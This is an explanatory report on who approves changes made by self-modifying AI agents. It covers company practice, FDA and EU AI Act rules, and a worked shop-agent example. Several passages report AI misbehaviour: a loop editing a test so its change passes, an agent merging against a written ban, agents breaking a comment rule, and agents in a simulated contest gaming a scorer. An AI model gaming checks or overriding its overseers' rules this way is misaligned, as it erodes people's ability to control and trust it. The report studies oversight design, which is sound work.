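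What an approver can contribute depends on how well they know the other parts of the system. Someone who knew only the clinic's booking code would have approved the date fix, which would have disrupted the laboratory's blood tests. Reviewing was also one way people learned how the other parts worked, as Microsoft's developers found. Wang counts building shared understanding as one of the two purposes of review.

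Naming owners for the core code preserves some of this, as long as the owners keep reading it. An owner who approves 40 changes a day from Claude's summaries will gradually become more familiar with the summaries than with the code.

### An agent that can approve

In March 2026, Anthropic said that its AI reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests, because "that's still a human call". In November it launched Claude Ship, a set of agents described in Pogorelec's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). One agent reviews a change, another fixes the problems that the review or tests find, and a third can approve the result. GitHub had already let its Copilot agent approve pull requests in September, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026).

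Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that the customer sets the limits through a policy file in the repository, which determines how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. This is almost exactly the older practice of standing approval, with a file in place of the list of standard changes.

Two details of the design matter for self-modification. The approvals agent reads the version of the policy already in force, so it judges a change that loosens the policy by the existing rules. And the command that hands a change over to Claude won't commit edits to files that set rules, including Claude's own standing instructions. Osmani (2026) notes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that a person has to commit those edits separately. This protects the instructions only from that one command, but it is sensible to require a person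 to commit changes to such files.

Older approval rules can also let customers merge changes with less human review than they intended. Many teams require a certain number of approvals before a change can merge, and GitHub can count a bot's approval towards that number. A team that required two approvals in 2020 meant two people, but a bot's approval can count as one of them. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* therefore warns that a count isn't enough, and that the rule has to require a person's approval.

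Anthropic's general advice to customers is stricter than its own practice. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends that the code's owner approve every pull request, that an agent be unable to approve its own changes, and that agents do nothing past the gate to live systems. It also suggests rerunning 20 to 50 real tasks whenever somebody changes an agent's instructions, which would reveal a collapse in performance but not a decline of a few percentage points. The gap between advice and practice is reasonable because Anthropic spent months measuring its reviewer against its own staff, and a new customer hasn't done so.

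### A rewrite that nobody could read

The clearest case in which line-by-line approval was impossible is the translation of Bun, the program that Claude Code runs on, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 27 working weeks to read a program of that length. The supervising engineer could direct the work and look at selected parts, but had to rely on tests to check whether the new version behaved like the old one.

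A translation is unusually easy to test because the old program supplies the right answer for almost any input, so a tester can run both versions and compare the results. Shihipar told Willison that a codebase is a specification, and perhaps the only complete one a team has. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, and an improved prompt is supposed to behave differently from the old one.

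Anthropic used the new version internally first and, as Willison found, appears to have begun shipping it to all Claude Code users on 17 June. Those users' experience since then provides an outside check that most of the company's claims lack. Their use would expose crashes quickly, but not a rare security flaw. The Bun rewrite shows that good tests and a staged rollout can replace reading the code for one very large change that was meant to alter nothing users could see.

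### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

A figure from Google DeepMind seems to show much more human involvement. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

The 88% doesn't measure approval, so it can't be compared with the Claude Code team's zero, one or two approvers. A person can steer a change by rewording a request halfway through without ever reading the result, and a change that needed no help can still go to a reviewer before it merges, as it normally would at Google. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company had long required review of nearly every change. No outsider has published a check of the 88% or of the Claude Code team's approver numbers.

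One team at OpenAI required less human approval than is general practice at either company. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an internal product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code. Over five months, the team, which began with three engineers, merged about 1,500 pull requests. People could review them but didn't have to, and agents did nearly all the reviewing. The team kept few checks that could block a change, reasoning that at this volume mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work.

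Under this approach, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code that the agent had copied from its own earlier work. They then wrote their standards into the repository and had Codex look for violations on a schedule and propose repairs. Most of the repairs took less than a minute to review and were merged automatically.

Lopopolo acknowledges that such light checks would be irresponsible in other settings. The product was new and its users were mostly inside the company, so a bad change could do only limited harm. The account describes well what a small team can do when mistakes have minor consequences, but it gives no failure rates.

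### A project that bans agents from acting alone

LLVM, an open-source toolkit that many compilers depend on, takes the opposite position and requires a person in the loop. Its policy lets contributors use any AI tools they like, but they must read and review everything a model writes before they ask anyone else to look at it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, such as GitHub's @claude agent. It also bans review bots from posting comments that no person has checked.

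The policy's stated reason is to save reviewers' time, not safety, although a fault in a compiler can spread into every program it builds. A model can produce a change in minutes, and a volunteer may need an evening to review it. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the change is worth to the project. Requiring contributors to read the change first moves part of that work back to them.

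The Claude Code team is also short of reviewers but reached the opposite conclusion, largely because it pays for the review agents, controls who can submit changes, and can release to its own staff first. LLVM accepts work from strangers, and an agent's owner may have disappeared by the time someone finds a fault. Neither has published a comparison of failure rates with and without human approval, so the disagreement rests on judgement about the drawbacks of each approach.

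LLVM forbids people from using AI on the simple tasks it reserves for newcomers, because those tasks exist to train future maintainers. A project that leaves all such tasks to agents may later have nobody who can review more difficult changes.

The policy allows automatic evidence. One of its examples of a good contribution is a change that comes with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's behaviour. A person still has to approve the change, but can spend the time deciding whether it belongs in LLVM.

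## How do laws and regulated industries treat changes approved in advance?

Anthropic and LLVM set their own rules for approving changes and can alter them at any time. Companies that make medical devices or trade shares by computer have less freedom, because lawmakers and regulators decide when a changed system needs new approval. Some regulators approve a planned set of changes in advance, while others require a named person to approve each important change. Few lawmakers or regulators wrote their rules with self-modifying agents in mind, so applying the rules to such agents takes some interpretation.

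### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement works better for a hip implant than for a program that the manufacturer wants to retrain every few months.

In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application for a medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. This is standing approval, much like an ITIL standard change, except that a government agency grants it.

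FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. The details here follow the previous version, from December 2024. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the December version, agency staff stressed that plans are optional and that the law allows them for every type of device, with or without AI.

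The FDA expects a plan to have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a small number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also has to explain whether people or software will put the change into effect, how often updates will come, and whether all devices will get the same one.
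- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people and programs doing the training.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This prevents it from rerunning a test until the device passes by luck.

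The protocol should also require comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original device, to catch small losses that add up over many updates.

### A permitted change and a forbidden one

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program for intensive care units that reads a patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real episodes it detects (its sensitivity) stays within an agreed margin of the original device's.

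The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points. The retrained version must then detect more than 87%. It gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 895 of the 1,000 episodes in the test data, or 89.5%. If the original figure of 90% is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the new version runs from about 87.6% to 91.4%. The whole interval is above 87%, so the manufacturer can release the update without applying to the FDA, though it has to change the device's labelling, inform users and keep a record.

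If the manufacturer had tested only 200 episodes and detected 179, the sensitivity would again be 89.5%, but the interval would start at about 85.3% and the update would fail. The plan therefore counts the uncertainty from a small test set against the manufacturer, whereas a gate based only on the score would accept both results.

In the FDA's example of a forbidden change, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer would like to advertise this but needs a new application to do so, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The new ability may be valuable, but a nurse may respond quite differently to a warning about a patient who still seems well than to an alarm, and nobody has assessed that use.

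Two of the FDA's other examples show where else a plan ends.

| Device | Change | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that analyses photographs of skin lesions | Works on two more smartphones | No | Their cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications, and performance matches the original |
| Same program | Accepts images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes | The plan doesn't include that technology |
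| Same program | Gives its analysis to patients instead of doctors | Yes | Patients face risks that the plan doesn't address |
| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retrained for patients with one condition, at certain sites | No | The manufacturer followed the plan and its protocol |
| Same program | Same retraining, but checked against a different reference standard | Yes | The manufacturer departed from the protocol |

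The last row is the most relevant to self-modifying loops. A reference standard supplies the correct answers for a test, so replacing it is similar to editing a scorer. The manufacturer had to replace the standard and may have picked a better one, but it still lost its standing approval for the change because the FDA had judged the change and the test together.

A manufacturer generally needs a new application to amend an authorised plan, so it can't use the plan to loosen its own limits. If it makes a significant change outside the plan, it may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop the sales.

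### Would a self-modifying agent qualify?

Under the guidance, the FDA is willing to consider plans for software that implements changes automatically. It regards such software as more complex, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates, and encourages them to discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

Much of the guidance is about retraining models, and it doesn't mention harnesses or prompts. These aren't exempt, though, because rewriting a prompt could easily have a significant effect on a device. A manufacturer would need a new application or a plan that covers the rewrite.

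Writing a plan specific enough for the FDA would be difficult. For example, nobody could have listed in advance the instruction about small parishes that GEPA added to its question-answering prompt. A manufacturer could instead describe a class of edits, such as rewording one paragraph of up to 200 words without altering what the device is for, and require each edit to pass a demanding test. It is unclear whether the FDA would accept that as a description of specific changes. Its decision would probably depend on how much harm the worst paragraph allowed under the plan could do.

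Few manufacturers have tried even the ordinary version of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans.

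The study calls the low number a missed opportunity and suggests that unidentified barriers may be responsible. The number is low partly because the first final guidance appeared only in December 2024, and because a manufacturer that doesn't expect to change its software has no use for a plan. The study didn't compare the safety of devices with and without plans. The FDA's scheme is carefully designed, but there isn't yet much experience to judge it by.

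### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale. The assessment covers the Act's requirements for such systems, which include accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include some in regulated products, such as machinery, and some with uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants.

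Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new assessment after such a change, even if only the current user will keep using the system.

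The same paragraph has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The exception works much like an FDA plan.

Suppose a provider sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a loop rewrites the program's prompt every week. One rewrite makes the program worse at recognising foreign qualifications, and its accuracy falls below the level the provider declared. If the provider's assessment never mentioned the loop, the rewrite is a substantial modification. If the assessment described the loop, its limits and its tests, it is less clear whether the rewrite counts as one. If the program starts assessing current employees for promotion, it has a new purpose that the provider hasn't assessed.

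A system that rewrites its prompt but not its weights may still count as one that "continues to learn". The best evidence for this is the European Commission's *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a prompt optimiser well and isn't limited to changes in weights. However, neither that description nor the two articles mention prompts or harnesses.

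The recital is also stricter than the definition in Article 3(23), because it treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" compliance, while the definition requires that the change actually affect it. The recital's examples are a different operating system or software architecture, and an agent that reorganises its own harness could well meet that description. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and can't override them.

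The bigger uncertainty is how precisely a provider must determine changes in advance. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of them and of the technical measures that keep the system compliant. A description such as "The loop may rewrite the prompt whenever the score rises" covers a process but hardly identifies any change. If regulators reject such descriptions, most current loops will fall outside the exception, but if they accept them, a provider could exempt almost anything by describing it in advance. A sensible compromise would be to accept a described process only if it comes with firm limits on what the loop can edit and a test that the loop can't influence.

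The Act also relies heavily on the provider's honesty. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider does its own conformity assessment without an outside body. The provider also judges whether a change is substantial and, if it is, assesses the changed system. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a plan before it takes effect.

These rules can also apply to customers, because under Article 25 anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An employer that buys the ranking program and lets its own agent rewrite the prompt could become responsible for a conformity assessment without realising it.

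The European Commission is preparing guidance on substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, deals only with which systems count as high-risk. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, reported in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that the guidance on modification was still in preparation in June. The Commission doesn't seem to have published it since.

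An amendment of July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, no provider has to decide under the Act whether a weekly prompt change requires a new assessment.

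### Trading algorithms need a named person

The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms whose algorithms place orders on financial markets. Before a firm releases or substantially updates such an algorithm, it must test the algorithm separately from live trading and get authorisation from a person designated by senior management. A designated person must also review any material change to the live trading environment beforehand, in more depth for bigger changes.

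An accident in the US illustrates why a regulator might want this. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. An obsolete function on that server sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

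Someone who read only the new code could easily have missed the fault, because the obsolete function was still on the eighth server. Limits on trading would have reduced the loss, and the EU regulation also requires these. Before release, a firm must cap the number and value of an algorithm's orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of instruments and markets it can trade in. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

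The regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's plan, so a firm can't get a single authorisation for a year of material changes. But it doesn't define a material change, so a firm whose algorithm constantly adjusts its own settings can argue that the adjustments are part of the authorised design. That argument is reasonable if the settings stay within a tested range, but much less convincing if a language model rewrites the trading strategy overnight.

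The record-keeping rule is hard to apply to automated changes. For each material change, the firm has to record what changed and when, which person made the change and which person approved it. When a loop makes the change, the firm could name the employee who started the loop, but that employee may never have seen the change. The regulation doesn't mention prompts or harnesses, though both would be part of the trading system if a language model helped place orders.

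### US banks have less guidance than before

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to keep in reserve. From 2011, the main American guidance on checking these models was a letter known as SR 11-7. It said that material changes to a model should go through validation, a critical check by people who didn't build the model, and that banks should review every model at least once a year.

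On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the letter with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a booklet for bank examiners, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance is looser about changes. How often and how thoroughly a bank validates a model now depends partly on how often and how extensively the model changes. A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. The guidance still recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing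 in the bank to get it changed.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and even they don't have to follow it. The Federal Reserve says supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model makes the bank unsafe or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls. The guidance therefore doesn't apply to a bank's AI agent, its harness or its prompts, but it does apply to a conventional credit-scoring model, even if an agent adjusts it. A bank could have an established process for validating the credit model but no official advice about the agent that changes it every night.

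The agencies know about this gap and, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is defensible to wait for evidence before writing rules about a technology that changes every few months, but in the meantime the exclusion covers the systems that can change most without anybody noticing.

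### Do frontier AI laws reach changes inside a lab?

The newest laws apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

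The framework required by SB 53 has to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks. A loop in which a frontier model rewrites the tools that monitor it seems to belong in these assessments, while a loop that shortens a coding assistant's replies probably doesn't.

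However, SB 53 doesn't make anyone responsible for approving changes. It requires developers to publish a report only when they give outsiders access to a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Each developer decides, in its own framework, which modifications are substantial. The law doesn't mention harnesses or prompts. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would not have required a report, because they altered only the harness around models that were already public.

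A developer also has to report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases in which a model deceives the developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that secretly disabled its own monitor might qualify, but ordinary reward hacking would not, no matter how often it happened.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These summaries list no duty to get approval for changes to a harness or prompt.

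The audits could still matter. If a developer commits in its framework that no agent can edit the tests its changes must pass, an auditor can ask to see the permissions. Without that commitment, the auditor has much less to check. All three states leave most of the details to the developer, so a company with an ambitious framework has more ways to break the law than a company with a vague one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to naming the harness. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories report on each model's risks. They have to update the report if they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. According to the code, such reasons can include giving the model additional tools or materially changing how it fits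 into larger systems. Signatories should also evaluate a model with tools and scaffolding (another word for the harness) like those it will have in use.

That covers a major redesign of an agent, but it doesn't clearly cover 1,000 small edits to a prompt, none of which is material by itself. The code doesn't require a person to approve any of these edits.

The code does require companies to settle who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's Commitment 8, under which a company must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people who do these tasks must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company with a self-modifying agent would therefore have to assign responsibility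 for owning the risk from the loop and for providing assurance about it. Giving these two tasks to different people would be useful, since the team that runs a loop has an interest in believing its scores.

In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence may eventually go further. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. In company accounting, "internal controls" include rules about who can approve payments or alter the books, so the standards could reasonably cover who can change an agent's prompts and who can change its tests. No published text yet shows whether they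 will.

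## Where should approval and oversight apply?

Someone who runs a loop can choose from five rules for approval. A person can approve every change, only changes to certain layers, or only changes that can reach something important. A person can also approve the loop once and let it run, or check its changes afterwards. Each rule lets different mistakes through, and most organisations use a mix.

Take an online shop with an AI agent that answers customers' messages. Every night, a loop reads the day's failed conversations and edits the agent's harness. In one week it keeps four changes:

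- On Monday it shortens the prompt from 900 words to 600 to save money. One of the deleted sentences told the agent to check who is writing before discussing an order.
- On Tuesday it raises the retry limit, so the agent attempts a failed request to another system up to 10 times instead of 3.
- On Wednesday it adds a tool that sends refunds through the shop's payment service. Until then, the agent had passed refund requests to staff.
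- On Thursday it edits a test. The test expected the agent to pass refund requests to staff, so the agent had failed it since Wednesday.

Each change has a sensible reason. Even the edited test is right if the shop wants the agent to give refunds. But the second and third changes are dangerous together. If the payment service sends a £40 refund and is too slow to confirm it, the agent will try again. Unless the service detects duplicates, the customer could get £400 in repeated refunds.

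### Approve every change

Under this rule, all four changes wait for a person, and four a week is easy to manage. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes a much busier project. Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, phone and computer software that will hold people's private data. In 108 days, Whelk had 2,364 commits, 1,551 of which list an AI model as co-author.

Whelk's agents write the code, run the checks and respond to reviews. They can't merge a change, mark a task as done, choose the next task or start a release. An agent that needs a decision asks Grazier one specific question and can't answer it itself. A panel of reviewer agents reads every change, but its verdict is advisory. In Grazier's view, an agent can find a problem but can't decide that it is acceptable.

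The advantage is that nobody has to predict which changes will be dangerous. A shop owner who saw the refund tool would ask about it even if no rule mentioned money.

Reading every change takes time. Grazier keeps each change under 1,500 handwritten lines and expects it to merge on the day an agent opens it. Cisco's reviewers caught fewer faults when they read faster than 500 lines an hour, and at that speed the largest permitted change takes three hours to read. Grazier accepts being the bottleneck and forbids agents from proposing sampled review, review tiers or any kind of work that ships on tests alone. Grazier argues that a long queue means somebody divided the work into pieces that were too large.

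Smaller pieces are easier to read, but the total number of lines stays the same. In practice, the rule limits the agents to the speed of one careful reader. That pace is reasonable for Whelk but impossible for Anthropic, which has 30,000 changes a day.

Reading every change also misses some faults. The shop's owner might notice the missing sentence about identity, but could hardly predict how deleting the other 280 or so words will affect the agent's replies. Approving the higher retry limit on Tuesday would have been correct, because the refund tool didn't exist yet. On Wednesday, only someone who remembered Tuesday's change would see the danger.

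### Approve by layer

The shop could instead require approval for changes to code and model weights, but not for changes to settings and prompts. This is easy to automate because a file's location usually shows which of these it contains. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had strict release processes for code and faster ones for configuration before their outages.

Strict treatment makes the most sense for weights, which nobody can read and which several services may share, as in Irregular's experiment.

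In the example, the shorter prompt and the higher retry limit go live without approval, while the refund tool is held for approval because it is new code. But in many harnesses an agent can add a tool by naming an existing service in a settings file, and then the refund tool would count as configuration and go live without approval. The edited test might also avoid approval, because a test program is code but its expected answers may be in a data file. Salesforce, for example, merges changes to evaluation datasets without human review.

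The rule can also influence which repairs the loop makes. If code changes wait two days for approval and prompt changes go live immediately, editing the prompt is the quickest way to raise the score. The loop might then add a line asking the model not to send a refund twice, when the shop needs code that makes a second refund impossible.

### Approve by what a change can reach

A third rule depends on what a change could affect, regardless of the type of file. A person must approve any change that affects permissions, the gate and its tests, the logs, the system that proposes changes, or a model that other systems share. The refund tool needs approval because it lets the agent move money, and the edited test needs approval because the tests determine which later changes are accepted. The changes to the prompt and the retry limit go live without a person's approval.

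Ouroboros, an agent that rewrites its own core code, is the closest working example. Razzhigaev and colleagues write that changes to prompts, tests, tools, the choice of model, review rules and recovery procedures can all affect security. Members of the public who talk to the agent can't directly make it save code or restart. Helper agents can write patches, but only the parent agent can commit them. Restoring an earlier reviewed version needs no new review, which is sensible because waiting for approval would prolong an outage.

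Anthropic's code owners, who must approve changes to the system prompt and core code, follow a mixture of this rule and the previous one.

Somebody has to list what each file and setting can affect, and keep the list current. The shop's new retry limit might have affected only delivery enquiries on Tuesday, but on Wednesday it began to affect the shop's bank account, although nobody had changed the setting. Whoever approves a new permission should therefore also review the existing settings that now apply to it. Ouroboros has a whole-repository review that checks for such connections, but the owner can select a mode that skips it.

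This rule is hard to apply to prompts because a prompt can affect everything the agent does. If every prompt edit needs approval, there may be few changes left to automate. The shop would do better to enforce its most important instructions in software rather than in the prompt. For example, if the software shows the agent an order only after the customer has given a matching order number and email address, deleting the prompt's sentence about identity does much less harm.

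Some proposals sort whole systems by reach. 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site whose title means "When AI starts building itself", suggests five levels:

1. Ordinary help with research needs no extra rules.
2. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal must run in isolation and keep logs.
3. Systems that form their own hypotheses and alter their own structure get limited resources and permissions, and must pass outside tests.
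4. Systems that do most of the research process need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement is banned in principle.

The essay adds four "gates", which restrict a system's ability to modify itself, its access to key resources, its control over its own evaluation, and its deployment. At the deployment gate, people must approve all major changes.

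Separating the proposer from the evaluator is good practice in a loop of any size. But the levels apply to systems, so the shop's loop would be at the same level on Monday and Wednesday. A person would see the refund tool only if somebody considered it "major".

### Putting new tools into live use

New tools and skills should have a separate approval step because they extend what an agent can reach. In the Infinity Machine, an agent can request a new tool. A second agent writes the tool and its tests, and the kernel reruns those tests before the first agent can use the tool. Ganesan also requires new skills to pass a prepared test case.

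The shop's refund tool would pass such tests if it sent the right amount to the right customer, whether or not the shop wanted its agent to issue refunds. Letting the agent issue refunds is a business decision, and a person should make it.

Ouroboros includes that decision for the skills it offers. Installing one automatically starts a security review, and the owner then decides whether to turn the skill on. The shop could do something similar by letting the loop build and test its refund tool with a fake payment service. A member of staff would then put the tool into live use by giving it the real payment credentials, which it needs to send any money.

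This takes a few minutes per tool, which is little work if the loop adds one a month but much more with a harness like Pi, in which an agent writes new extensions as it goes. There, the shop could require approval only for tools that need a new credential or can reach a new outside service.

### Approve the loop once

Under this rule, a person approves the process before it starts, much as the FDA does with its predetermined change control plans. The shop's owner would have to settle five things:

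- The goal is to resolve more conversations without staff, at no higher cost.
- The tests are 500 old conversations that the loop can't edit, plus others it never sees.
- The edit scope is the prompt and the retry limit, which must stay between 1 and 5.
- The budget is £50 a night.
- Rollback restores the last approved version if complaints rise by a fifth.

The shorter prompt then goes live if it passes the tests. The loop can't raise the retry limit to 10, add the refund tool or edit the tests, so nobody has to review those changes.

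This works best for frequent, small changes within a narrow scope. The shop does lose a refund tool that might have been a good idea. Grazier's agents can add suggestions to a backlog but can't promote them, and the shop could adopt the same rule.

If the owner had approved "the agent's harness" as the edit scope, all four changes would have gone live with a person's approval on record. Writing good limits and assembling tests both take work. The rule also misses any harm that the tests don't cover. If none of the 500 conversations involves a stranger asking about somebody else's order, the loop can delete the sentence about identity without lowering its score.

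In Ganesan's design, each proposed edit also comes with a prediction of which tasks it will fix, and the kernel compares the prediction with the results. If a proposer's predictions keep failing, the kernel uses that proposer less often. This could help the shop tell whether an edit worked for the stated reason or passed by luck.

Approving a loop includes approving its scorer. Ganesan normally requires a person to approve any scorer that an agent has written, but in the system's fully autonomous mode machine checks replace that approval. The kernel runs the scorer on at least four cases with known results, and another agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the scorer will accept. In one run, this agent rejected a task because it cited an outdated record. The same checks later missed the scorer with the reversed scale. A person might have missed it too, but approval happens only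 once per loop, so skipping it saves little time.

### Check afterwards

Under the last rule, every change goes live and people review changes later. They can read a sample of changes and require new approval once the system differs too much from the version they last approved. Anthropic samples its automated approvals, and the OpenAI team whose agents wrote an entire product came close to this rule by making review optional.

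Reviewing a sample of changes takes the least human time per change, so it suits large numbers of changes that people can easily undo. But a small sample misses most individual mistakes. If four changes contain mistakes and a shop's owner reads one change in ten at random, there is a 66% chance that the owner reads none of those four.

The limit on accumulated change catches gradual drift that no single edit reveals. Counting edited lines is the simplest way to measure drift, but it can understate a major change, since a refund tool may take only 40 lines. A better measure is to replay a fixed set of old conversations through the current version and the last approved one, and count how often their behaviour differs. If each edit independently changed the agent's behaviour in 2% of conversations, 20 edits would change it in about a third. With a limit of 10%, the sixth edit would require a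 person's approval. There is little evidence about where to set such a limit, so the shop would have to start with a guess.

Checking changes only after they are made fails when harm comes quickly or can't be undone. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents complained to the organisers, and one sent a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed within about half an hour of the discovery, and people read the complaints only afterwards.

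The experiment ran in an isolated system, so the organisers lost nothing by reading the logs late. But if 50 of the shop's customers request £40 refunds on a Saturday while the payment service is slow, the shop could pay out as much as £20,000 instead of £2,000. On Monday the logs would let staff work out exactly what had happened, but rolling back the change wouldn't recover the money.

| Rule | Goes live that week without a person | Best suited to | Main cost | What it misses | Who uses or proposes it |
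|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | Nothing | Few changes and a reader who knows the system | Reading time | Side effects of prompts; changes that are harmful only together | Grazier, LLVM |
| Approve by layer | Prompt, retry limit; perhaps the tool and test, depending on the file | Changes to weights | Low, because a program can sort files | Harmful settings and prompts | CrowdStrike and Cloudflare before their outages |
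| Approve by reach | Prompt, retry limit | Agents with varied powers | Keeping a current list of what affects what | Indirect effects, such as retries on refunds | Ouroboros, partly Anthropic |
| Approve the loop once | Prompt | Many small edits in a narrow scope | Writing limits and tests | Anything the tests don't measure | FDA, Infinity Machine |
| Check afterwards | All four | Large numbers of changes that people can undo | Harm before the check | Fast or permanent damage | Anthropic for some changes, one OpenAI team |

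Approval by reach is the best starting point for the shop because it catches the two changes that could do the most damage, and the owner would have few others to review. The owner could then approve a narrow loop for the prompt and the retry limit, and use replays to check for drift.

### Written rules and enforced permissions

Any of these rules can be written in an agent's instructions or enforced by a technical restriction. In August, Grazier told the agents on the project to write no comments in the code, but seven weeks later there were about 1,200 new ones. Another written rule prohibited agents from merging changes, but an agent merged one on 24 September. Four days later, Grazier changed the server's permissions to block agents from merging, and none had done so again by mid-November.

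The seven weeks without a merge are weak evidence by themselves that the restriction works, because Grazier mentions only one merge in the ten weeks before it. Stronger evidence is that the server refuses the request whatever the agent's reason. Grazier found that agents follow written rules until they have a good local reason to make an exception, and that they can usually find one. Each of the 1,200 comments was a small, defensible exception. Grazier now writes an automatic check for any behaviour that matters and leaves the rest to the agents.

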